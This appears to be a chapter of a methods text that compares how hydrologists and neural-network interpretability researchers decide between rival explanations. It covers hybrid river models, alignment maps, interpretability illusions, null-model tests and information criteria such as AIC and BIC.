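Wang and Gupta (2026), in *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, varied structure much more systematically. They built river models from a unit that Wang and Gupta (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Physical-Conceptual Catchment-Scale Hydrological Modeling using the Mass-Conserving-Perceptron*, describe as a store of water with learned outlets:

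$$X_{t+1} = X_t - G^{O}_t X_t - G^{L}_t X_t + U_t$$

Here *X* is the water in the store, *U* is the water entering it, *G*ᴼ is the fraction that leaves as streamflow, and *G*ᴸ is the fraction lost, mostly to evaporation. Training determines how these two fractions, called gates, depend on conditions such as the amount of water stored, but the water always balances regardless of the training result.

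Wang and Gupta varied the number of stores, which they call states, from one to five, and separately varied whether the states could share information. With sharing, the gates of one state can depend on the water level in another, but no extra water moves between them. For comparison, they trained LSTMs, a standard type of recurrent network that does not have to conserve water.

They trained every model separately for each of 513 catchments in the United States. In each catchment, half of the 9,862 daily flow records served for training, a quarter for choosing among the candidate structures, and a quarter for the final test. Keeping the last two apart matters because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that does well by luck. They scored the models with a version of the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines correlation, variability and bias:

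$$KGE_{ss} = 1 - \frac{1 - KGE}{\sqrt{2}}$$

As with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average flow.

When Wang and Gupta allowed only one state, the median score was 0.83. It rose to 0.89 with up to two states and to only 0.90 with up to five, although the average number of parameters more than tripled between two and five. The candidates included LSTMs, which levelled off in the same way when considered alone, so the pattern does not depend on conserving water.

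Models that allowed sharing scored slightly higher than models with more states but no sharing. Among the water-conserving models, those with at most two states and sharing allowed had a median score of 0.87, against 0.85 for those with up to five separate states. Under a second rule for choosing structures, the medians were 0.88 and 0.85. The models with sharing averaged 26 parameters against 43 for the others, so size cannot explain their advantage. Among models built only from snow-storing units, those with two sharing states scored 0.84 and those with five separate states scored 0.83.

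Good scores did not identify a single structure. In one formulation, Wang and Gupta prescribed the route of the meltwater, either through the soil store or straight to the river. In the other, a snow unit and a soil unit worked in parallel, with weights learned in training. Each formulation had six candidate structures. The structures selected under the two formulations were the same in only 34 per cent of catchments, but had the same number of states in about 75 per cent.

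The agreement on the number of states is weaker than it looks. The only choices were one state or two, and both formulations usually chose two: the first in 338 catchments and the second in 437. If the choices were unrelated, they would still agree in

$$\frac{338}{513}\cdot\frac{437}{513} + \frac{175}{513}\cdot\frac{76}{513} \approx 61\%$$

of catchments. The observed 75 per cent is higher than this, but not by a wide margin.

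Wang and Gupta's experiment shows how much structure a model needs to predict streamflow. They do not conclude that most catchments contain two physical stores. Training on streamflow can change what a unit does, so that the "snow" unit no longer represents snow, and hybrid bucket models raise a similar problem. To learn what the states represent, Wang and Gupta recommend comparing them with measurements of snow, soil moisture and groundwater.

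### Enforcing one physical law

Sometimes a researcher can add a single constraint to an existing network. LSTMs predict river flow better than traditional catchment models, and the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that this might be because the traditional models conserve mass. A traditional model has to account for all the water in the rainfall record, even when the record is wrong, while an LSTM can learn to correct for the errors.

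Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested this idea by comparing an ordinary LSTM with one that has to conserve water. They also included the Sacramento model, one of the four that supplied parts for FUSE. The models predicted flow in 530 American basins from two rainfall datasets that disagree about the total amount of rain. For each model, Frame and colleagues averaged the predictions of eight copies with different random starts. The median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies were:

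| Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The mass constraint accounted for about 0.01 of the 0.12 gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model with Daymet data, and none of the gap with NLDAS data. If conserving mass were the main handicap, the constrained LSTM would have scored close to the Sacramento model. Frame and colleagues conclude that Beven's effect is real but small, and that the traditional model's other equations cause most of its errors.

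Another of their measures, mutual information, supports a less confident conclusion. It measures how much information the predictions contain about the observed flow. With Daymet it was 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.37 for the constrained version and 0.33 for the Sacramento model. On this measure the constraint accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model, and the NLDAS figures give a similar share.

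The two LSTMs also differed in ways other than the constraint. The constrained LSTM had 64 memory cells and the ordinary one had 128. The constrained LSTM received rainfall in its original units, while the ordinary one received rescaled values, and it computed streamflow by adding up the water leaving its cells. Frame and colleagues treat the difference in performance between the two as an upper limit on the harm done by the constraint. That holds only if the other changes did not help the constrained LSTM, but they gave it fewer cells because it worked better that way.

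### Holding part of a network fixed while the rest learns

Structural comparisons can also test an account of how a circuit forms. Singh and colleagues studied why induction heads tend to appear suddenly. Their transformer was given two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third image that matched one of the first two. The labels changed at random from one example to the next, so the network could not memorise them. For a long time it picked at random between the two labels in the example, then its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent as the induction heads formed.

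They suspected that the circuit has several parts, each useless until the others work. A toy version shows why this would produce a long wait. Suppose a network has to learn three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose product should be 1. Training changes *a* at a rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If all three start at 0.1, then *bc* is 0.01 and *a* hardly moves. The same is true of *b* and *c*, so learning is slow until all three have grown. Fixing *b* and *c* at 1 from the start makes *a* begin learning about a hundred times faster and approach 1 along a smooth curve.

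Singh and colleagues did the equivalent in the transformer and called it clamping. From the first training step, they overwrote chosen activations with the values a perfectly working part would produce, and trained the rest of the network. They used a single second-layer head to keep the circuit simple.

| What they clamped | How the error fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long wait, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
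| First-layer attention to the preceding token | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer does | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short wait, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | Nearly smooth |
| Everything needed to find the matching image | Smooth |

They concluded that three parts have to develop together. The first layer has to carry information forward from the preceding position, and the induction head has to match the current image with the earlier one and copy the earlier image's label. Researchers had mostly focused on matching and assumed that copying was easy to learn.

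A further experiment by Singh and colleagues supports this division. Using more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the whole circuit, so the researchers could not have identified the part responsible from that delay alone.

Clamping shows what the remaining parts could learn if the clamped ones already worked. In ordinary training, the parts are only partly formed for much of the time, and the network may pass through solutions that clamping rules out. The transformer also had only two layers and no MLP blocks, so larger language models may form induction heads differently.

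Preventing a circuit from forming is harder than supplying part of it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes attempts to train language models without induction heads. Resetting the weights of any head that began to behave like an induction head left the model with more of them than ordinary training produces. Penalising the characteristic attention pattern reduced that pattern, but some of the penalised models still learned to continue repeated random sequences by reading the information from neighbouring positions. Researchers who try to train a network without a particular mechanism should therefore check that it has not learned another version of that mechanism.

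## How a wrong mechanism can fit well

A trained component can also bypass a structure that researchers impose on it, and the resulting model may still fit very well. In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) showed how far this can go in river models of 669 catchments in Great Britain. They combined an LSTM with a process model built from stores and flows, like the FUSE models. Ordinary calibration gives a process model one set of parameters for the whole record. In these hybrids, the LSTM sets new parameters every day from the past year's weather and some facts about the catchment, and the process model uses them to calculate the river's flow.

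They tried three process models. The first was a standard model with five stores. The second was a single bucket, which keeps the water balance and releases part of its contents each day. In the third, which was deliberately absurd, rain falls straight into the groundwater store, moves to the store for shallow sideways flow, then rises into the soil, and reaches the river only from the soil.

| Process model | Median efficiency without the LSTM | Median efficiency with the LSTM | Soil-moisture correlation with the LSTM |
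|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Absurd | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

An LSTM that predicted the flow without a process model scored 0.87. The three process models rank as a hydrologist would expect when used without an LSTM, with a gap of 0.25 between the best and the worst. Adding the LSTM shrinks that gap to 0.06 and puts the bucket ahead of the standard model. The absurd hybrid also beat the ordinary, separately calibrated standard model in 60 per cent of the catchments.

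Suppose the bucket holds *S* millimetres of water and releases *S*/*k* per day. With a fixed *k*, the equation is a real claim about drainage, because the same value has to work in floods and in droughts. That claim nearly disappears if the LSTM can set a new *k* every day. The permitted range for *k* was 1 to 500, so a bucket holding 100 mm could release anything from 0.2 to 100 mm in a day. An LSTM can predict the flow well without a process model, so it can also learn daily values of *k* that produce roughly the right flow.

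The soil-moisture figures come from a check that should have been independent. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the water in each hybrid's store with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land-surface conditions that they had not used in training. All three hybrids did well, and the absurd one did almost exactly as well as the standard one. This is probably because soil moisture depends strongly on rain and evaporation, which every model receives as input. Almost any store that fills with rain and empties through evaporation will correlate with real soil moisture. An outside measurement helps to choose between rival models only if they predict different values for it.

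Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore warn against using such hybrids to compare process models or test multiple working hypotheses, especially by score alone. Their comparison was well controlled in most respects, since all the hybrids had the same kind of LSTM, the same data and the same scoring. But the LSTM was flexible enough to cancel most of the difference under study.

### Measuring how much the flexible part compensates

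The daily parameters contain some evidence of this compensation. If a process model described a catchment perfectly, its best parameters would never change. In one British catchment, the LSTM varied several of the standard model's parameters with the seasons, and some of this variation made physical sense, because dry soil conducts water less well. In another, it changed most of the parameters rapidly, and the hybrid also improved far more on the standard model there, raising the efficiency from 0.73 to 0.90.

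Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, turned this observation into a measure. They record the LSTM's hidden states, the numbers from which its last layer computes the day's parameters, and estimate their entropy:

$$H(X) = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx$$

Here *X* is the vector of hidden states and *p* is its probability density over the test period. Entropy is low if the states stay in a small region and high if they range widely. For continuous quantities, entropy can be negative, so −150 is lower than −110. The reference is an LSTM of the same size that predicts the flow by itself. If a hybrid's entropy is below the reference, the process model presumably made the LSTM's task easier. If it is above, the imposed structure forced the LSTM's hidden states to vary more.

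A superfluous parameter that hardly varies lowers the entropy of the parameters, so this measure can make a model with one parameter too many appear better than the true one. Using the hidden states instead avoids this problem because every LSTM in a comparison has the same number of them.

To test the measure, they generated artificial river flow from a known model, a single store with outflow *Q* = *S*^β/*k*, with β = 1.2 and *k* = 24. They then paired LSTMs with four structures, and all four combinations reproduced the flow almost perfectly.

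| Structure | What the LSTM did with the parameters | Entropy compared with the LSTM alone |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | Held them nearly constant, at the true values | Lower |
| The true one plus an unnecessary threshold | Set the threshold to zero and recovered the true values | Lower, though above the true structure |
| One store with linear outflow and an overflow | Varied *k* with the flow | Higher |
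| Two stores with linear outflow | Varied both values of *k* with the flow | Highest |

A little algebra explains the third row. For *S*/*k* to equal *S*^1.2/24, *k* must be 24/*S*^0.2, which is 15.1 when the store holds 10 mm and 9.6 when it holds 100 mm. The LSTM raised *k* in dry spells and lowered it in wet ones, as this requires. These four structures could not be distinguished by efficiency score, but the entropy ranked them correctly.

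The measure did much worse on real rivers. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues retrained the three British hybrids and an LSTM on 671 catchments. The median entropy was −151 for the LSTM alone, −128 for the absurd hybrid, −113 for the standard one and −111 for the bucket. The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91 per cent of catchments, so none of the process models made prediction easier there. The standard model had the lowest entropy in only eight catchments. By this measure, the absurd model usually needed the least compensation of the three, even though we know it is wrong.

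In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) explain why the absurd model fit well in one catchment. The LSTM adjusted the groundwater store's drainage so its contents hardly changed and most of the rain passed straight through. It also kept the soil's capacity close to the amount of water already in the soil, so any additional water overflowed at once. With two of its three stores bypassed, the model behaved like a single store with some delay, which is a reasonable model of a river. The LSTM could do this with relatively little variation in its hidden states. The stores kept their original names, but the "soil" store no longer represented anything like soil. The paper says that the LSTM tends to overwrite the prescribed structure "silently".

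Low entropy can therefore mean that the imposed structure was right or that the LSTM could easily rebuild it, and researchers have to look at the parameters to tell which. Entropy also depends on how many parameters the LSTM can adjust. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let it vary only one of the standard model's eight parameters, entropy was higher than when it could vary all eight, although the structure was the same. Entropy is thus useful for detecting compensation, but a poor way to rank hypotheses by how close they are to the truth.

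### Alignment maps that can match anything

In tests of a mechanistic hypothesis, the flexible part is usually the alignment map, which researchers often train to make the proposed algorithm fit as well as possible. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between two inputs, and rotates them back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible.

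A rotation is a fairly limited kind of map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires such a limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They proved that if the map can take any reversible form, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof needs some further assumptions:

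- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Each layer's activations are different for every input, so no information about the input is lost.
- In each layer, some set of activations would produce any desired output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.

The network that adds *a*, *b* and *c* shows why this kind of freedom defeats the test. Suppose it adds *a* and *b* first, but someone wants to show that it starts with *b* + *c*. There are 1,000 possible inputs, each with its own activations. A free map can translate the activations for (1, 2, 3) into two labels, "*b* + *c* is 5" and "the input was (1, 2, 3)". For the source (4, 5, 9), the first label is "*b* + *c* is 14". Swapping in that label produces "*b* + *c* is 14, the input was (1, 2, 3)", a combination that no real input produces. Nothing restricts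 how the map translates this combination back, so the map can turn it into activations that make the network output 15, as the false hypothesis predicts. The map itself supplies the sum 1 + 14, by acting as a lookup table of correct answers.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to determine whether the items matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With rotations, algorithms that first compare the items within a pair fitted the early layers well and the third layer badly, which seemed to show where the network made the comparison. With more flexible maps, the same algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparison happened. The most flexible map reached more than 80 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which copies the first item,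 stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues think the map they used was too small for it.

They found the same in language models on the IOI task of choosing between two names. The hypothesis was that an internal variable records the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps matched this hypothesis perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost 100 per cent from before the first step to the end of training. A rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to 100 per cent only at the end of training.

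Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that rotations are the right kind of map, but they say that they cannot justify it formally. Some rotations also scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so a rotation may itself "learn the task" to some extent. The dilemma in the paper's title is that an unrestricted map can fit a mechanism that is not there, but a restricted one can miss a real mechanism. For example, a researcher who permits only rotations will reject a correct hypothesis if the network stores a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate.

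One of their results suggests that testing on names absent from the training data is a partial remedy. The flexible maps scored badly on prompts with such names. A lookup table for familiar names has no entries for new ones, so these tests will expose some of the maps that have only memorised answers. Testing on new prompts with familiar names did not expose them, because the maps scored well on those prompts.

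### Directions that work by an unused route

Restricting the map to a single direction in activation space does not remove the problem either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A network takes a number *x*, computes three activations, and outputs *x* again:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

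The input appears to reach the output through *h*₃. The activation *h*₁, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. *h*₂, which they call dormant, could affect the output but is always zero.

When the base input is 3 and the source input is 7, patching *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone doesn't change the output. But suppose the patch is along the diagonal direction halfway between them. The base and source differ along this direction because of *h*₁, and the patch spreads that difference equally over *h*₁ and *h*₂. The activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. A researcher would expect this output from patching the direction that carries the input. Yet replacing both *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their source values gives (7, 0, 3) and leaves the output at 3.

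Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They looked for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had shown that some heads write this information to the residual stream and that the name movers read it a little later. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two sets of heads but contributes very little to the circuit. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on that block and on the residual stream just after it, then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

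| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| The direction DAS found in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction DAS found in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

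The direction in the MLP block accounts for almost half of the preference, although replacing the entire block slightly strengthens the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot reach the output also eliminates most of the effect, even though that part should be irrelevant. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the difference, because the test prompts used new names, objects and sentence patterns.

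Directions like the one in the MLP block are probably common. The block's last step turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from everything that follows. This leaves many disconnected directions that a search can combine with a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

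There is a complication, which they acknowledge. In the three-activation network, the words "dormant" and "disconnected" depend on which directions we choose to describe it with. Here is the effect of patching from 7 into 3 along three directions at right angles:

| Direction patched | Change in output |
|---|---|
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ in equal parts | +4 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ in equal and opposite parts | −4 |
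| *h*₃ | +4 |
| All three | +4 |

We could say that *h*₃ carries the input and the other two effects cancel, or that the first direction carries the input and *h*₃ and the second direction cancel. Both descriptions give the same output for every patch, so no experiment on this network can decide between them. In GPT-2, the corresponding redescription would have to mix the MLP block's activations with those of the residual stream, and these are separate parts of the architecture. The argument that the MLP direction is an illusion therefore depends on treating those parts as the right units. Most researchers would treat them that way, but Hu and colleagues point out that the choice of unit is itself a hypothesis.

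The last table also illustrates a more general result. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) noticed that patching a direction found by DAS often changes the output more than patching the whole state does. This was true even of the trustworthy direction in GPT-2's residual stream, which scored 140.7 per cent against 123.6 for the whole stream. They prove that if we split a state into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. In the small network the sum is exact (4 − 4 + 4 = 4). A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction, and that can happen whether or not the part isolates the variable under study.

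Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the usual objective for training DAS. It rewards any increase in the probability of the desired answer, so the search favours directions with the largest effect, including effects that the rest of the state normally cancels. In one small language model given film reviews, patching the learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input. The learned directions then had close to that effect. At most of the places they tested inside the network, directions trained with the usual objective had a larger effect than patching the whole state. At some of those places, patching the whole state had no significant effect.

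When two hypotheses place a variable in different layers, the one with the larger learned effect is not necessarily better supported. Researchers should at least report the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, which requires no training and so cannot benefit from it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, disputed Makelov and colleagues' interpretation in a 2024 reply. One of their arguments, as summarised by Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, is that an explanation found by DAS is useful whatever pathway it uses, because it still lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. This is a fair defence of DAS as a tool for control. It is less convincing as a defence of the claim that the MLP block carries the information about name order, because if it did, replacing the whole block should matter,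 and replacing it did not.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

The three-activation network has two equally good descriptions. Méloux and colleagues studied how many explanations an ordinary trained network could have, using networks small enough to check nearly all the possibilities. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

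They searched in both ways that interpretability researchers use. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations and with the labels of the neurons feeding into it.

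Several labels often fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. If we count everything above 0.3 as true, the neuron computes OR. If we put the threshold at 0.7, it computes AND. Each choice affects which labels are possible for later neurons, and the combinations multiply. On average, each circuit had 535.8 complete sets of consistent labels, or 45,543 across all 85 circuits.

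The other way is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to test every possible placement of two candidate algorithms in the network. They found 159 placements with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. Altogether they had 45,702 explanations. Most were incompatible with one another by their definition, which treats the same algorithm in two places as two explanations.

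That definition may be a little strict, because a network with redundant pathways could carry out one algorithm in two places, and then both explanations would be true. But this exception does not cover two different algorithms that both fit the same neurons.

The interventions did rule out most algorithms in another network trained on XOR. Of all 56 formulas of limited length, only four had a placement that passed. Labelling circuits was much more permissive and produced 114,230 explanations of the same network. Interventions therefore separate hypotheses better than consistent labels do, though several hypotheses can still pass.

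The problem grew with network size. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and that of perfect placements from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had only one perfect placement, and none had only one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, for up to about four operations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

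These networks are tiny, and nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a language model. XOR is also an unusually weak test because, apart from noise, it has only four possible inputs. An interchange intervention on one variable therefore has just sixteen pairs of base and source, too few to rule out many explanations. A language model has vastly more inputs on which rival explanations could disagree, but it also has far more places where an explanation's variables could be located. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

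This is equifinality again, as in the French Broad River. Hydrologists can respond by measuring something besides the flow, such as soil moisture or groundwater. Méloux and colleagues could not take more measurements, because they already had every activation and had tried every input. Their only remaining option was to change the standard that an explanation has to meet.

### Narrowing the field

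One way to raise the standard is to require an explanation to account for the whole network. The 85 XOR circuits passed a test in which the rest of the network had been deleted, but in the intact network the rest is still running. Méloux and colleagues suggest returning to the full theory of causal abstraction, which requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's states, and asking for causal evidence that whatever an explanation leaves out does not matter. This would rule out circuits that work alone but that the network does not use. If a network has two working routes, the researcher would also have to describe both.

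They are more doubtful about simply choosing the smallest circuit. Two quite different circuits may differ in size by only one neuron, which seems a weak reason to believe one and dismiss the other. Training does not necessarily find the smallest solution.

Restricting the alignment map is easier in practice. A researcher can decide before the experiment to allow only rotations, or only single neurons, and use the same kind of map for every hypothesis. This keeps the comparison fair, but the result still depends on an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues advise making that choice case by case, and otherwise examining how the score changes as the map becomes more flexible. If one hypothesis fits with a simple map and its rival needs an eight-layer network, the first is better supported, although there is no accepted formula for weighing complexity against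 accuracy.

The last option is to accept that several explanations may be equally good. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions about motion, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. The two descriptions of the three-activation network are equivalent in the same way, but most rival explanations of trained networks agree only on the experiments already run. For example, the absurd river model and the standard one gave similar flows and soil moisture, but they imply very different amounts of water in the ground, which a hydrologist could measure.

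Whether the difference matters also depends on what the explanation is for. A small edit to the weights of one MLP block can make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Hase and colleagues found that such edits work even in blocks where the fact does not seem to be stored, and Makelov and colleagues show that they can do so by opening a dormant pathway. Any of these blocks will do if the goal is only to make the model answer "Rome", but a successful edit does not show where the model stored "Paris".

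## Deciding whether a better fit favours one explanation

Suppose two explanations of a network's behaviour both do well, and one fits slightly better. The better fit may reflect the mechanism, but it may also come from luck, from extra adjustable parts, or from prompts that happened to suit one explanation. A researcher can check these possibilities in order:

1. Does each explanation score higher than a null model, in which the claimed mechanism is absent?
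2. Is the gain in fit large enough to justify any extra flexibility?
3. Did the better explanation correctly predict something new that its rival got wrong?
4. If several explanations remain, should the researcher choose one or report them all?

### Beating a null model

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain where the signal appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. Such an analysis tests so many places that some will pass by luck unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose a similar check for neural networks, in which the researcher repeats the whole analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism.

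The check needs a statistic *T* that measures fit, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. The researcher computes *T* for the trained network, then makes *B* copies with random weights and applies the same method to each. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\big[T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\big]}{B+1}$$

where *T*obs is the trained network's score and *T*b is the score of random copy *b*. If 3 of 100 random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to the top and bottom keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level, however few copies there are. Even 20 copies can give a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

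The random copies must go through every step of the method, including any search for a good alignment map. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible map scored more than 80 per cent on a network with random weights, so a score of 80 per cent with that map on a trained network would be no evidence of a mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on BERT, an early language model, using probes that distinguish favourable from unfavourable film reviews. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. Presumably a random network still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn which words go with which kind of review. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the test. The other layers may still contain the information, since much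 of it is already in the token embeddings, the vectors with which a network first represents each token.

The right null model depends on the claim being tested. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38 per cent. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random layers, so training had added something there. A null model with random embeddings could not have separated what the layers added from what the embeddings already contained.

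A random circuit from the same trained network is a natural null model for a claim about a circuit. Shi and colleagues used random circuits in some of their tests of six published circuits. They also set three stricter tests of whether a circuit preserves, localises and minimally contains the mechanism. The preservation and localisation tests are the same as their tests for sufficiency and necessity.

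The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary connections. Removing any connection changes the score a little, so Shi and colleagues measured how much removing an irrelevant one changes it. They added random paths to the circuit, which they assumed were irrelevant, and removed one of the new connections each time. Removing an original connection should change the score more than at least 90 per cent of these removals do. A circuit fails if any of its connections clearly falls short of this threshold, after a correction for the number of connections tested.

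| Circuit | Preserves the mechanism | Localises it | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (hand-coded) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of "x" characters (hand-coded) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between two names (IOI) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

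In the last task, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the circuit for this task, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

The comparison with random circuits is much easier to pass. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits to test whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90 per cent of all such circuits. Significance at the 5 per cent level required it to beat at least 96 of the 100. The IOI and later-year circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the network's connections, and the other two circuits from trained networks passed when the random circuits contained 30 per cent. The IOI circuit fails all three strict tests but is far better than a random selection of connections.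 It captures something important about the task, but it leaves out part of the mechanism and includes unnecessary parts.

When Shi and colleagues replaced values with those from a matched input, removing the IOI or later-year circuit did more damage than removing the entire network. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage done by removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit's quality.

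Null models can rule out an explanation, but they are a poor way to rank two. If one explanation has a p-value of 0.03 and its rival has 0.08, only the first is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. To find out which is better, the researcher has to compare them directly on the same prompts.

### Charging for flexibility

Hypotheses are easiest to compare directly if each one assigns a probability to every answer the network might give. Each hypothesis's fit can then be measured by its log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the network's actual answers. The log-likelihood is usually negative, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. A hypothesis with more free parameters, meaning numbers the researcher adjusts to improve the fit, has an advantage because it can fit accidents of the data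 as well as real patterns.

Two standard formulas charge for this advantage, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln\hat L, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln\hat L$$

Here *k* is the number of free parameters, *n* is the number of observations, and ln *L̂* is the log-likelihood after the researcher has chosen the best parameter values. Lower scores are better. Suppose a researcher fits two hypotheses to a network's answers on the same 1,000 test prompts:

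| | Free parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 2 | −520 | 1044 | 1054 |
| H2 | 12 | −500 | 1024 | 1083 |

AIC favours H2 by 20 points, but BIC favours H1 by 29. In units of log-likelihood, the AIC penalty is 1 per parameter, and the BIC penalty is half the logarithm of 1,000, or about 3.5. H2's ten extra parameters improved the log-likelihood by 20, an average of 2 each, which is more than the AIC penalty but less than the BIC penalty.

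The charges differ because the formulas have different purposes. AIC estimates how well each fitted hypothesis would predict new data from the same source. An unnecessary parameter does only slight harm to such predictions, so the charge is small. BIC is meant to show which hypothesis the data make more probable, and it does this by approximating a Bayes factor:

$$\mathrm{BF}_{12} = \frac{p(D\mid H_1)}{p(D\mid H_2)}, \qquad p(D\mid H) = \int p(D\mid\theta,H)\,p(\theta\mid H)\,d\theta$$

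*D* is the data and *θ* the free parameters. The integral averages the fit over all the parameter values the hypothesis allowed before anyone saw the data, weighted by how plausible each value was then. A flexible hypothesis gets a low average if most of its allowed values fit badly, even if its best value fits very well.

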